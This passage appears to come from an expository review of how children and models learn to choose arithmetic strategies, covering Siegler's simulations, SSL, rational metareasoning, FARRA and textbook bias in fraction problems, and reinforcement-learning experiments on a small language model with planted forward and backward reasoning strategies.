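In the 1984 simulation, recall came first and counting was the fallback. The 1988 version treats recall as one of three competing strategies, alongside counting from one and the min strategy. The probability of choosing strategy *s* is

$$P(s) = \frac{S_s}{\sum_j S_j}$$

where $S_s$ is the strength of that strategy and the sum runs over all the strategies. Strengths of 6, 3 and 1 would give probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the simulation chooses recall but the answer fails the confidence criterion, it chooses again by the same rule until some strategy produces an answer.

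The strength of a strategy on a given problem combines its past speed and accuracy on that problem (local strength) with its record on all problems (global strength). Only global strength counts on a sum the simulation has not tried before. A newly discovered strategy has no record, so the simulation would have zero probability of choosing it, and the strategy could never build a record. Siegler therefore gave new strategies temporary "novelty points". If the existing strategies have a total strength of 9, a bonus of 3 gives the new one a 25% chance of use (3 out of 12). The bonus shrinks as the simulation gains experience with the strategy.

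Under this rule, even a weak strategy is still used on some trials, which is one way to produce overlapping waves. Always choosing the strongest strategy would work better once the strengths were accurate, but early in learning it could lock in whichever strategy happened to succeed first.

Local strength lets the simulation treat 9 + 1 and 5 + 5 differently. Siegler built in the extra difficulty young children have counting on from an arbitrary number. In the table below, which uses invented values, each count from one takes 0.5 seconds and has a 2% chance of error, and each count in the min strategy takes 1.2 seconds and has a 6% chance of error.

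| Problem | Strategy | Counts | Time | Chance of a correct answer | Correct answers per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 + 1 | Counting from one | 10 | 5.0 s | 82% | 9.8 |
| 9 + 1 | Min | 1 | 1.2 s | 94% | 47.0 |
| 5 + 5 | Counting from one | 10 | 5.0 s | 82% | 9.8 |
| 5 + 5 | Min | 5 | 6.0 s | 73% | 7.3 |

If strength were the number of correct answers per minute on each problem, the min strategy would account for 83% of the counting trials on 9 + 1 and 43% on 5 + 5. The simulation tries both strategies on both problems and adjusts their strengths according to the speed and accuracy of each attempt, rather than starting with these figures. On 5 + 5, global strength favors the min strategy, which does better on sums in general. Counting from one still becomes the most common strategy on problems like this for a while, until the link between problem and answer is strong enough for recall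 to overtake it.

### Building new strategies and rejecting faulty ones

Neither the 1988 simulation nor its 1995 successor, ASCM, could invent a strategy, though ASCM added a record of how well each strategy worked on problems with particular features. Shrager and Siegler (1998) added strategy discovery in *SCADS*, which combines ASCM's learned associations with a second system that revises strategies. Siegler describes three parts of this second system.

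The first part is a limited supply of attention, which the simulation uses to carry out any strategy it has not yet mastered. As the strategy becomes automatic, attention is freed for the second part, a pair of rules for changing strategies. One rule deletes steps that repeat earlier work. If a strategy succeeds more often with its steps in a particular order, the other rule creates a version that always uses that order.

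These rules can turn a slow method into a fast one. In the sum strategy, which many young children learn first, a child solving 2 + 3 counts out two fingers, counts out three more and then counts all five, which takes ten counts. If she drops the repeated counting, she counts once from one to five, which is called the "shortcut sum". If she also starts with the larger number and skips the count up to it, she says only "4, 5", which is the min strategy. Attention becomes free only when a strategy is running smoothly, so the simulation can make these discoveries without failing first.

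The rules also generate faulty strategies, such as counting the first number twice, which for 2 + 3 means counting out two and then two again. The third part of the system, the goal sketch, checks whether a proposed strategy represents both numbers and includes both in the total. If a strategy fails this check, the simulation discards it without trying it. Siegler and Kevin Crowley had found that five-year-olds understand addition well enough to evaluate both familiar and new strategies, which makes such a check plausible. FARRA, a later simulation of fraction arithmetic, has no such check and does use faulty procedures.

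*SCADS* lists eight parallels between the simulation's behaviour and children's, including that it discovers the same strategies in the same order and at first generalizes each one narrowly. The eight are not equally good evidence. Shrager and Siegler added the goal sketch because preschoolers had invented no illegitimate strategies, so the fact that the simulation also invents none is not an independent test.

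In 2005, Siegler and Araya extended the simulation to Siegler and Stern's shortcut problems, such as 18 + 7 − 7. The extended version, SCADS\*, learns which features of a problem matter. For example, the shortcut works when the last two numbers are equal, whatever the colour of the print. SCADS\* compares how often a strategy does unusually well when a feature is present and when it is absent. If the difference stays large for several trials, the feature begins to affect the strategy's strength.

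SCADS\* also offers an explanation of why children use the shortcut before they report it. The simulation can report a strategy only when the number of uses multiplied by the average time per use exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 10, it can report a 12-second calculation after one use, but a 2.5-second shortcut only after five. Siegler and Araya designed the simulation to reproduce this sequence, so it shows only that such a mechanism could work.

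### Whether trial and error could be enough

The argument for the goal sketch is that something must filter out children's bad ideas before they act on them, because children almost never try faulty strategies. A learner who combined counting steps at random and kept the combinations that earned a reward would try many faulty methods along the way, but the preschoolers in Siegler and Jenkins's study did not. Crowley, Shrager and Siegler (1997), in *Strategy Discovery as a Competitive Negotiation between Metacognitive and Associative Mechanisms*, argued that neither associations nor explicit understanding alone could explain why children's strategies are varied but rarely faulty. They proposed that the two compete for control.

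Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland (2014), in *Two Plus Three Is Five*, pointed out that SCADS assumes a child who is still learning to add already knows what makes a method of addition valid, but does not explain how she learned it. Their reinforcement-learning model of the same preschoolers has no goal sketch.

The model has an "actor", which stores a tendency to take each possible action in each situation, and a "critic", which predicts the reward to come. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. A situation consists of the number of raised fingers and the last number spoken. The five actions are to count out the first number, count out the second, count the raised fingers, raise one more finger while saying the next number, and give the last number spoken as the answer.

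Hansen and colleagues started the model with the sum strategy and a weak habit of continuing to count. On 2 + 3, after counting to "two", the model sometimes continues with "three, four, five" instead of starting again at "one". If it recognizes five as the answer and stops, it has used the shortcut sum and earns its reward sooner. The min strategy depends on memory. After counting out three many times, the model can retrieve the result and continue from there. Starting with the larger number leads to the reward faster, so the model gradually does this more often.

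Hansen and colleagues found that the model made errors on 13.4% of trials, compared with 15% for the children. They found no cases where the model counted one number twice. Most of the errors they classified were failures of recall. The only other sizeable group came from counting past the answer, which children occasionally do too. But the researchers classified only the most common error sequences, which covered just over half of the errors, so they may have missed rare faulty methods.

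The model is also narrow. It covers only the ten sums with totals up to five and learns how to choose its steps on each one separately, so it cannot show how practice on 24 + 3 changes what a child does on 7 + 4. Much of its success comes from starting with a correct strategy and a helpful habit, although the same is true of children who can already count and add on their fingers. The near-absence of faulty strategies is good evidence that children do not assemble methods from random steps, but much weaker evidence against reward-driven exploration that starts from a correct procedure and changes it a little at a time. Exploration in reasoning models is closer to this second kind, because they also begin reinforcement learning with procedures from earlier training.

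In SCADS, a child using the shortcut sum keeps track of how much of the second number she has counted, while in the reinforcement-learning model she keeps counting until she recognizes the total. Hansen and colleagues therefore predict that children who are just starting to use the shortcut will sometimes count past the answer.

Reinforcement learning may still be too slow to explain human discovery. He and Lieder (2025), in *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery*, modelled adults doing a planning task that required a strategy new to them. The share of people's strategies that suited the task rose from 0.79% on the first trial to 28.57% after 120 trials. The model, which used a policy-gradient method from the same family as GRPO, could discover the strategy, but more slowly than people. Adding an internal reward for useful information, a personal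 penalty for effort or an estimate of the value of stopping did not close the gap. Hansen and colleagues note that SCADS, by contrast, changes strategies far faster than children do.

### Learning which strategy works on average

Rieskamp and Otto applied a similar choice rule to adults in their strategy selection learning (SSL) theory. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, gives the equations. Each strategy *i* has an expectancy, *q*, which plays the same role as strength in Siegler's simulations. A person chooses strategies in proportion to their expectancies, and the payoff *r* from each trial adds to the expectancy of the strategy she used:

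$$q_{t+1}(i) = q_t(i) + r_t(i)$$

The expectancies of the other strategies stay the same. At the start,

$$q_1(i) = r_{\text{correct}} \cdot w \cdot \beta_i$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the payoff for a correct answer, $\beta_i$ is the person's initial preference for the strategy (these preferences add up to 1), and $w$ determines how much experience it takes to change those preferences.

Rieskamp used the theory to reanalyse an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks, in which people repeatedly predicted which of two companies' shares would do better. A correct prediction earned 7 pence, and each of six pieces of information cost 1 penny. Someone who bought all six could make at most a penny, whereas blind guessing earned 3.5 pence on average. Anyone who had worked out the costs would have bought little information from the start. Yet in the fitted model, people started with a slight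 preference, 59% to 41%, for weighing up several pieces of information over relying on the single most useful one. They came to favour the cheaper strategy with experience.

The average value of *w* was 18, as if people began with 18 successes to divide between the two strategies. In Rieskamp's example, someone who divides them 15 to 3 has only a 17% chance of using the less favoured strategy. That strategy needs at least 12 successes to become equally likely, or more if the favourite keeps earning rewards. A long record of success can therefore make people slow to give up a strategy after the task changes. Rieskamp uses this to explain why participants in an experiment by Bröder and Schiffer adapted slowly to new conditions.

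SSL keeps only one expectancy for each strategy across all problems, so it can learn that a strategy works well on average but not to use one strategy on 9 + 1 and another on 5 + 5.

### Predicting the value of each strategy

Lieder and Griffiths proposed that people learn to predict how accurate and how slow each strategy will be on the particular problem they face. They called their account rational metareasoning, meaning reasoning about how best to reason. The value of using strategy *s* on a problem is the expected reward minus the cost of the expected time:

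$$\text{Value}(s, \text{problem}) = E[U \mid s, \text{problem}] - \gamma \, E[T \mid s, \text{problem}]$$

Here *U* is the reward, *T* is the time taken and γ is the penalty for each unit of time. The model estimates the expected reward and expected time from features of the problem. For addition, these features are the two numbers and the strength of the best-remembered answer.

In the simulation, each count takes half a second and has a 4% chance of error, and a correct answer is worth 100 seconds of the child's time. A strategy's value in seconds is therefore 100 times its chance of success, minus the time it takes. The table applies this to 2 + 5. The chances of recalling the answer correctly are invented, and the chances of counting correctly ignore cases where two errors cancel out.

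| Strategy | Counts | Chance of a correct answer | Time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 14 | 56% | 7.0 s | 49.5 |
| Shortcut sum | 7 | 75% | 3.5 s | 71.6 |
| Min | 2 | 92% | 1.0 s | 91.2 |
| Recall, early in practice | none | 60% | 0.5 s | 59.5 |
| Recall, after practice | none | 97% | 0.5 s | 96.5 |

The min strategy is best until recall becomes reliable, because accuracy matters far more than speed here. A child with an unreliable memory would do better to recall only if a correct answer were worth less than about 1.6 seconds.

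Under the proportional rule, a child early in practice whose strengths equalled these values would use the min strategy on only about a third of trials. Lieder and Griffiths's model instead chooses the strategy with the highest predicted value. To keep exploring, it makes each prediction from a random draw of plausible estimates, a method called Thompson sampling. Estimates for a strategy the model has little experience with vary widely, so that strategy sometimes gets the highest prediction. The model's choices vary less as evidence accumulates and its estimates become more certain, whereas in Siegler's model a weaker strategy keeps some share of the trials as long as it has some strength.

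The two models are about equally good at reproducing children's shift from the sum strategy to faster counting and then to recall. Lieder and Griffiths added the shortcut sum after 90 problems and the min strategy after 95, so their model explains how children choose strategies but not how they discover them. When they removed the penalty for time spent, the simulated children went straight from the sum strategy to recall and never took up the min strategy.

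### Experiments that separate the models

Because children's addition could not settle the matter, Lieder and Griffiths looked for tasks in which the best strategy depends on visible features of the problem. In one experiment, 100 adults learned two ways of sorting a list of numbers. Cocktail sort is faster for short or nearly sorted lists, and merge sort is faster for long lists that are nearly in reverse order. Cocktail sort was faster on most of the practice lists, so a learner who tracked only average performance would have kept using it for every list.

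People mostly did not do this. They chose merge sort for 82% of the long reversed lists, but for only 30% of the long lists that were nearly in order and 27% of the short ones. 83% of participants adapted their choices to the list in this way, compared with 70.5% of simulated participants in the metareasoning model. SCADS reached 59%, but only when Lieder and Griffiths gave it categories designed for the experiment, and no version of SSL reproduced the pattern.

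Another experiment mixed two kinds of lending decision. On half the trials, relying on the most trustworthy rating of each company gave the right answer, and on the other half it was better to weigh all the ratings. The two strategies disagreed on every trial, so always using the same one would have been right only half the time. People's choices matched the better strategy on 76.2% of trials, rising from 70.4% in the first ten to 80.4% in the last ten, while SSL and SCADS performed at chance. This result is less conclusive than that of the sorting experiment because people were already right 73% of the time on the first trial, and Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that participants might have used a single strategy that worked on both kinds of problem.

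Two more experiments tested whether people learn how much thinking is worth the time. Participants had a few minutes to choose among as many sets of gambles as they could, and could inspect the possible payoffs before choosing. In one experiment, inspecting the payoffs took more time than it was worth, and the share of problems on which people inspected any fell from 37% to 19%. In the other, low-stakes gambles became the only way to win points, and the share of these that people inspected rose from 49% to 59%. The metareasoning model predicted both changes but overestimated their size.

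SCADS did badly in several of these comparisons because it multiplies local strength by global strength. Suppose strategy A has a global strength of 90 and a local strength of 2 on one type of problem, while strategy B has a global strength of 10 and a local strength of 8. The products are 180 for A and 80 for B, so A remains stronger even though B works better on those problems. SCADS then uses A more often, which gives A more chances to gain strength. When Lieder and Griffiths trained SCADS on a set of risky choices, it always settled on a single strategy.

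The comparison was not entirely even, since Lieder and Griffiths chose the categories that SCADS used and tested the 1998 simulation rather than SCADS\*, which can learn which features matter. They also supplied the features from which their own model learned. SSL fitted people's choices in Rieskamp and Otto's original experiment better than metareasoning did, with a mean squared error of 0.0018 compared with 0.0043. In that experiment, one strategy was best throughout each condition, so people only needed to learn each strategy's average success. The evidence for feature-based choice comes from adults on tasks where the best strategy varies, and nobody has yet distinguished between the models using children's arithmetic.

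### A neural network that learns to count first

Rahman and Shrager (2025), in *A Small Math Model*, rebuilt the 1984 simulation as a small neural network with some of the components of a language model. The network works with the numbers 1 to 5. The 1984 simulation used built-in biases to represent a child's experience of counting, but the network learns to count from practice. To solve an addition problem, it can recall an answer or count on its fingers using the counting skill it has learned so far.

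The network decides between the two by measuring its confidence in the recalled answer. Rahman and Shrager estimate this from entropy, a measure of how widely the network spreads its probabilities over possible answers:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$$

where $p_a$ is the probability of answer *a*. If three answers have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.92 bits. If five answers are equally likely, it is about 2.32 bits. Low entropy therefore corresponds to a peaked distribution and high entropy to a flat one. When confidence is below a threshold, the network counts on its fingers and then trains on the answer it gets.

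Early in training, the network gives several different wrong answers to 3 + 4. It may repeat one of the numbers in the problem, answer 5 because that comes next in the sequence 3, 4, 5, or miscount and reach 6, 8 or 9. After 50,000 training steps, it almost always answers 7. Finger-counting becomes more common as the network learns to count, then declines unevenly to zero as recall replaces it. If addition practice begins too soon, the network's poor counting interferes with learning to add, but further training quickly corrects this.

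This rise and fall involves only one backup strategy. Rahman and Shrager have not yet tested whether the network can choose among several strategies based on the numbers in the problem, as Siegler's 1988 simulation does on 9 + 1 and 5 + 5. They plan to give it strategies that suit different sums, and eventually to test whether it can discover new strategies.

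## How biased practice teaches children to choose wrongly

The simulations of strategy choice all strengthen a strategy when it succeeds, and some also record which features of a problem went with success. This works well as long as the practice problems resemble the later ones. But suppose a child sees fractions with equal denominators almost only in addition and subtraction problems. She may treat equal denominators as a sign that the addition method applies, and wrongly use it to multiply 3/5 by 4/5. Children make this mistake very often.

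### The addition rule in the wrong place

In 1978, a national assessment asked American eighth graders whether 12/13 + 7/8 was closest to 1, 2, 19 or 21. Both fractions are nearly 1, so the answer is 2, but only 24% chose it. The most popular answers were 19, the sum of the numerators, and 21, the sum of the denominators. When researchers repeated the question in 2014, 27% got it right, according to the review by Siegler, Im and colleagues, *The Sleep of Reason Produces Monsters*.

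Siegler and Pyke looked more closely at such errors in 2013. They had sixth and eighth graders add, subtract, multiply and divide four pairs of fractions, two with equal denominators and two without. The children got 52% of the 16 problems right, but only 20% of the division problems. Wrong strategies caused 91% of the errors, and the rest were slips in carrying out a correct strategy.

Equal denominators made addition and subtraction easier, with 80% correct compared with 55% when the denominators differed. This is unsurprising, because the child can skip the step of finding a common denominator. In multiplication the effect was reversed: 37% correct with equal denominators and 58% with unequal ones. The standard method of multiplying fractions is the same in both cases, so the equal-denominator problems should have been no harder. (Siegler and colleagues give the last two figures for multiplication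 and division combined, but Tian, Leib and colleagues (2022), in *Biased Problem Distributions in Assignments Parallel Those in Textbooks*, give them for multiplication alone. That is almost certainly right. If the two operations together averaged about 47%, with division at 20%, the children would have been better at multiplying fractions than at adding them.)

The typical wrong answer to 3/5 × 4/5 is 12/5. To add 3/5 and 4/5, a child adds the numerators and keeps the denominator, which gives 7/5. If she does the same when multiplying, she multiplies 3 by 4, keeps the 5 and gets 12/5. Her arithmetic is right, but she should have multiplied the denominators too, which gives 12/25. Her answer is five times the correct answer.

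The same rule causes errors in division. The most common answer to 4/5 ÷ 3/5 was 1/5, given on 21% of trials, compared with 20% for the correct answer, 4/3 (or 20/15). A child can get 1/5 by keeping the 5 and dividing 4 by 3 without the remainder, or by subtracting instead of dividing. Children also make the reverse mistake of applying a multiplication rule to addition. Those who answer 1/2 + 1/3 with 2/5 are treating numerators and denominators separately, which is right for multiplication.

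Many of these children did know the correct method. Most of them used different strategies on at least one pair of nearly identical problems, such as 3/5 × 1/5 and 3/5 × 4/5, often one right and one wrong. (Siegler and colleagues give 65% as both the share of children who varied in this way and the share of differing pairs that mixed a right strategy with a wrong one, so neither use is safe to rely on.) The children were also not much more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones. Their variation was much less adaptive than that of a six-year-old who recalls the answer to 2 + 2 but counts on for 3 + 9.

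It can also persist for years. Di Lonardo Burr, Xu and Li (2026), in *Finding their way*, tested 1,055 students four times over fourth and fifth grade and found that the students held several misconceptions about fractions at once. Accuracy generally rose, but students often went back from correct answers to whole-number errors when lessons introduced a new topic such as decimals.

### What the textbooks contain

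Braithwaite, Pyke and Siegler counted the fraction problems in the fourth- to sixth-grade volumes of three popular American textbook series, leaving out word and estimation problems. Among problems with two fractions, 50% of the additions and subtractions had equal denominators, compared with 4% of the multiplications and divisions. Among problems with at least one fraction, 59% of the multiplications and divisions included a whole number, as in 6 × 3/5, compared with 4% of the additions and subtractions.

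Suppose a book has 100 two-fraction additions and subtractions, 50 of them with equal denominators, and 100 two-fraction multiplications and divisions, four of them with equal denominators. A child who saw equal denominators and applied the addition rule without looking at the sign would use the appropriate rule on 50 of the 54 such problems, or 93%. On Siegler and Pyke's test, the same habit would fail half the time, because as many multiplications and divisions as additions and subtractions had equal denominators.

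Textbooks also tend to group problems by type. In a chapter on adding fractions with equal denominators, the method that worked on the last ten problems will almost certainly work on the next, so a child has little reason to check the operation.

Teachers skip some textbook problems and add others, so their assignments could correct these imbalances. Tian and colleagues collected every problem that 14 teachers near Pittsburgh assigned during a school year, in class or as homework. Five of the six imbalances they had looked for, in fractions and decimals, also appeared in the assignments. Textbook counts are therefore a reasonable guide to what children practise, at least in schools like these.

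Children pick up these patterns although no one points them out. Braithwaite and Siegler (2018), in *Children learn spurious associations in their math textbooks*, showed sixth and eighth graders pairs of numbers and asked which operation was likely to go with them. For two fractions with equal denominators, such as 3/5 and 2/5, the children chose addition or subtraction more often than multiplication or division. For a whole number and a fraction, they chose multiplication or division more often. When asked to make up numbers for a given operation, they produced the same pairings. They also tended to come up with the fractions that appeared most often in textbooks, with a correlation of 0.78 between the two frequencies.

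Babari, Rütsche and Schalk (2026), in *Learning spurious associations from mathematics textbooks*, repeated and extended *Children learn spurious associations in their math textbooks* and also concluded that children learn such associations from the distribution of textbook problems. Both studies show that children know the pattern. Linking the pattern to their errors takes a further argument, because a child could know it and still ignore it when calculating.

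### A simulated student with a textbook

Braithwaite, Pyke and Siegler (2017) made that argument in *A computational model of fraction arithmetic*, using a simulation called FARRA. FARRA solves problems with rules, each of which has a condition and an action. One correct rule is roughly "if the problem is an addition and the denominators are equal, add the numerators and keep the denominator". FARRA also has a looser version that leaves the operation out of the condition: "if the denominators are equal, do whatever the sign says to the numerators and keep the denominator". All but one of its faulty strategy rules are correct rules loosened in this way. A few other rules produce execution errors, for example by changing a denominator without changing the numerator to match.

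Like Siegler's simulations of addition, FARRA is more likely to choose stronger rules when several fit a problem. Each use strengthens a rule, and a right answer strengthens it more than a wrong one. The loose rule gives the right answer to every addition with equal denominators, so on those problems it gains as much strength as the correct rule. It gives wrong answers to multiplications with equal denominators, but these make up only about 1% of the fraction problems in each textbook series, or about seven of the 659 problems that FARRA practised.

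FARRA's successor, UMA, uses a choice rule that makes the competition easy to follow. Braithwaite and Siegler, in *A Unified Model of Arithmetic with Whole Numbers, Fractions, and Decimals*, give each rule *r* an activation, *A*, which is the average of the weights that link it to the *n* features of the problem:

$$A(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{ir} \qquad\qquad P(r) = \frac{e^{gA(r)}}{\sum_k e^{gA(k)}}$$

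Here $w_{ir}$ is the weight between feature *i* and rule *r*, and *g* determines how strongly the choice favours the rule with the higher activation. Suppose that *g* is 1 and that practice has produced these invented weights.

| Feature of the problem | Weight for "keep the denominator" | Weight for "multiply both parts" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication sign | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Two fractions | 1.2 | 1.2 |
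| Equal denominators | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Unequal denominators | 0.3 | 2.4 |

On 3/5 × 1/4, the correct rule has an activation of (2.4 + 1.2 + 2.4) / 3 = 2.0 and the faulty rule has 0.5, so the simulated student multiplies both the numerators and the denominators 82% of the time. On 3/5 × 4/5, the correct rule's activation falls to 1.2 and the faulty rule's rises to 1.4, so the student does this only 45% of the time. The student has learned what a multiplication sign means, but the equal denominators outweigh it.

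Braithwaite, Pyke and Siegler created 1,000 simulated students by giving each copy of FARRA randomly chosen values for the learning rate, the reduction in reinforcement after a wrong answer, and the randomness of its choices. Each copy worked through the 659 problems in the order of one textbook series and then took Siegler and Pyke's test.

| | Children | FARRA |
|---|---|---|
| All problems correct | 52% | 52% |
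| Divisions correct | 20% | 26% |
| Errors due to a wrong strategy | 91% | 93% |
| Addition and subtraction correct, equal denominators | 80% | 81% |
| Addition and subtraction correct, unequal denominators | 55% | 46% |
| Multiplication correct, equal denominators | 37% | 40% |
| Multiplication correct, unequal denominators | 58% | 62% |
| Addition rule used to multiply or divide, equal denominators | 41% | 40% |
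| Addition rule used to multiply or divide, unequal denominators | 25% | 18% |

FARRA also tended to make the same mistakes as children. Across all the wrong answers, how often children gave an answer correlated at 0.88 with how often FARRA did. Braithwaite, Sprague and Siegler report in *Towards a Unified Theory of Rational Number Arithmetic* that the most common wrong answer was the same for both on 14 of the 16 problems. FARRA did about as well when it practised on a second textbook series and was tested on problems from a different study.

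Some of this agreement was built in, because researchers already knew that children misapply the addition rule and wrote a rule that does the same. But FARRA had to learn how often each error appears on each kind of problem, and it did so from ordinary textbook practice.

*Individual differences in fraction arithmetic learning* (Braithwaite, Leib and colleagues, 2019) later tested FARRA on a harder prediction, how children would differ from one another. Varying the model's settings produced four types of simulated student: those who used correct strategies nearly throughout, those who used the addition procedure for everything, those who used the multiplication procedure for everything, and those who mixed strategies within each operation. These patterns accounted for 90% of the children in Siegler and Pyke's study, and a second set of data gave similar results. The same textbook can therefore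 leave one learner with a single overused rule and another with several competing ones.

### Better practice and the errors that remain

If biased practice causes the errors, balanced practice should reduce them. Braithwaite, Pyke and Siegler gave FARRA three times as many problems, divided equally among the eight types on the test, and its accuracy rose from 52% to 80%. But they also improved the settings for learning and choice at the same time, so we can't credit the whole 28-point gain to balance, or even to practice. Runs that changed one thing at a time would show how much each change contributed.

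Equal practice on every type of problem didn't eliminate the remaining 20% of errors, even with more problems and better settings. FARRA's loose rules still earn reward whenever they happen to suit the problem, its choices are partly random, and it cannot detect that 12/5 is too big.

Multiplication with equal denominators may also be hard for a reason other than rarity. A child can wrongly apply the addition rule to 3/5 × 4/5 immediately, but to make the same error on 3/5 × 1/4, she must first convert the fractions to 12/20 and 5/20, then write 60/20. Equal denominators would therefore tempt children to make this error even if textbooks were balanced. Comparing how often each type of problem appears with how accurately children solve it cannot separate this temptation from a lack of practice.

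In *Distributions of Textbook Problems Predict Student Learning*, Tian, Braithwaite and Siegler found that 95% of textbook addition and subtraction problems with decimals had two decimals, while 61% of multiplication and division problems had a whole number and a decimal. In three sets of data, children did better on whichever kind was more common for the operation. In one set, they got 57% of the common multiplication and division problems right, but only 28% of the rare ones. Some of the rarer problems also required more calculation, however. For example, 4.74 × 1.5 takes more single-digit multiplications than 4.5 × 2. Braithwaite, Sprague and Siegler therefore matched addition and multiplication problems for the amount of calculation and gave them to 92 sixth and eighth graders. Accuracy still followed textbook frequency, and most errors again came from using a rule for another operation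 or kind of number, such as writing .4 × .2 = .8 by placing the decimal point as in addition.

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign children to different practice. McNeil, Fyfe and Dunwiddie ran one in 2015 on second graders' understanding of the equal sign. Many children take the sign as an instruction to add up, so they complete 8 + 4 = __ + 5 with 12, the sum of the numbers on the left, or 17, the sum of all three. In one analysis of middle-school textbooks, only 5% of problems had operations on both sides of the sign. Half the experiment's workbooks kept the usual problems, according to Siegler and colleagues, while the others had the same number of problems but included forms such as __ = 4 + 3. Children who used the modified workbook understood equality better immediately afterwards and five or six months later.

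This shows that changing the mix of practice can change a misconception without adding more practice. The study doesn't isolate the effect of frequency, because the modified workbook sometimes replaced the equal sign with the words "is the same amount as", which comes close to teaching the idea directly. The children also didn't have to choose between two procedures.

Siegler and Stern's randomized experiment on the shortcut for problems such as 18 + 7 − 7 is closer to the fraction errors in that respect, because practising only shortcut problems made children misapply the shortcut more often. Together, this experiment and the workbook study make it very likely that biased practice has a causal effect. It is much less certain how much of the difficulty with fractions biased practice explains.

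### Why whole numbers suffer less

Children almost never say that 3 × 5 is 3, but they often say that 3/5 × 1/5 is 3/5. Siegler and colleagues attribute the difference to understanding. Children have a goal sketch for whole-number multiplication, which they use to discard faulty strategies before trying them, but they seem to lack one for fractions. A child who knew that the product of two positive fractions below 1 is smaller than either fraction could reject 3/5, try the other method she knows, and be rewarded for it.

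UMA complicates this explanation. It has no conceptual knowledge, yet after practicing on problems from first- to sixth-grade textbooks, it made errors similar to children's with whole numbers as well as fractions and decimals. Differences in practice and in the number of steps that can go wrong may therefore account for some of the contrast. But UMA starts with the procedures that schools teach and doesn't invent new ones, so it can't explain why preschoolers avoid faulty strategies when they work out their own ways to add.

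Children sometimes have the relevant understanding but don't use it. In a study by Lortie-Forgues and Siegler, sixth and eighth graders correctly answered 95% of questions such as whether 6 + 0.182 is greater than 6. Yet children commonly calculate 5.1 + .46 as .97, which is less than 5.1. Braithwaite, Sprague and Siegler suggest that children consult what they know about numbers mainly when they doubt their procedure. The 92 children in their study thought aloud as they calculated and explained solutions afterwards. Many showed understanding only in their explanations, and children who used their understanding more while calculating also expressed doubt more often.

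This resembles the way a child falls back on counting when she can't confidently recall a sum. It also suggests why the fallback fails with fractions, since a child who is as sure of 12/5 as she would be of 12/25 has no reason to check her answer.

In multiplication, checking whether her answer is sensible might not help her. Lortie-Forgues and Siegler found that middle-school students, and even people training to be teachers, usually judged that multiplying a number by a decimal would make it larger, even when both numbers were between 0 and 1. Someone who believes this about fractions too would find 12/5 more sensible than 12/25. Balanced practice would give her more chances to find out that her rule fails, but she would also need to learn why.

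### Luchins's water jars

Learners can keep using a practised method even when they understand the problem. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated this in *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942) with water-measuring puzzles. In one, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off 21 and pour off 3 twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). Luchins gave people several puzzles in a row that this method solved.

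The next puzzle had jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The practised method still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3. Most people who had done the practice puzzles used the long method, while those who had not nearly always saw the short one. The long method gives the right amount, so checking the answer would never show that it was a poor choice.

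Luchins also included a puzzle that the long method could not solve. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the long method gives 42, but 28 − 3 gives 25. Many of the practised solvers missed this one-step subtraction. They had no misconception about water or subtraction, and they could see that 42 was wrong. Luchins had some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later puzzles, and more of them then found the short solutions.

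## Training experiments with strategies planted in advance

Luchins could explain why people kept using the long method because he had chosen their practice puzzles. With a language model, researchers can also choose which strategies it knows before practice begins. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) did this with two strategies that can solve the same arithmetic problems.

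### One problem solved forwards and backwards

The problems used arithmetic modulo 11, in which the only numbers are 0 to 10 and counting returns to 0 after 10, so 20 becomes 9. Krishnamurthy and colleagues disguised the numbers because a pretrained model has already learned ways of doing ordinary arithmetic. Each problem began with a new random code, in which "e2" might stand for 3.

An evaluation problem gives a starting number and a list of operations and asks for the result. An inversion problem gives the operations and the result and asks for the starting number. Forward reasoning follows the operations in order, and backward reasoning undoes them from last to first. Each strategy can solve both kinds of problem, but forward reasoning is simple on evaluation problems and needs algebra on inversion problems, while the reverse is true of backward reasoning. The table shows this for the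 operations "add 3, then multiply by 4", with the numbers already decoded. Multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 4, because 4 × 3 is 12, which is 1 modulo 11.

| Problem | Forward reasoning | Backward reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation: start with 2 and find the result | 2 + 3 = 5. Then 5 × 4 = 20, which is 9. | Call the result *r*. Undoing the multiplication gives 3*r*, and undoing the addition gives 3*r* − 3. This must equal 2, so 3*r* = 5 and *r* = 9. |
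| Inversion: the result is 9, find the start | Call the start *x*. The operations give 4*x* + 12, which is 4*x* + 1. This must equal 9, so 4*x* = 8 and *x* = 2. | 9 × 3 = 27, which is 5. Then 5 − 3 = 2. |

Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, using 2,048 worked solutions to problems with two to five operations. One version was trained only on forward solutions and another only on backward ones. The third was trained on both, with the strategy for each problem picked at random, so its examples contained no information about which strategy suited which problem. After fine-tuning, all three got about 80% of short problems right. The researchers then used reinforcement learning with GRPO on problems with six to nine operations, rewarding only correct final answers.

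| Accuracy on problems with 6–9 operations | Before reinforcement learning | After practice on 2–5 operations | After practice on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forward only** | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| **Backward only** | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
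| **Both strategies** | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |
| Evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

A guess among eleven numbers is right 9% of the time, so on long problems the unsuitable strategy was hardly better than guessing, and practice did not change this. The model with both strategies started out less accurate than the forward-only model but ended up far more accurate.

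### Choosing better and calculating better

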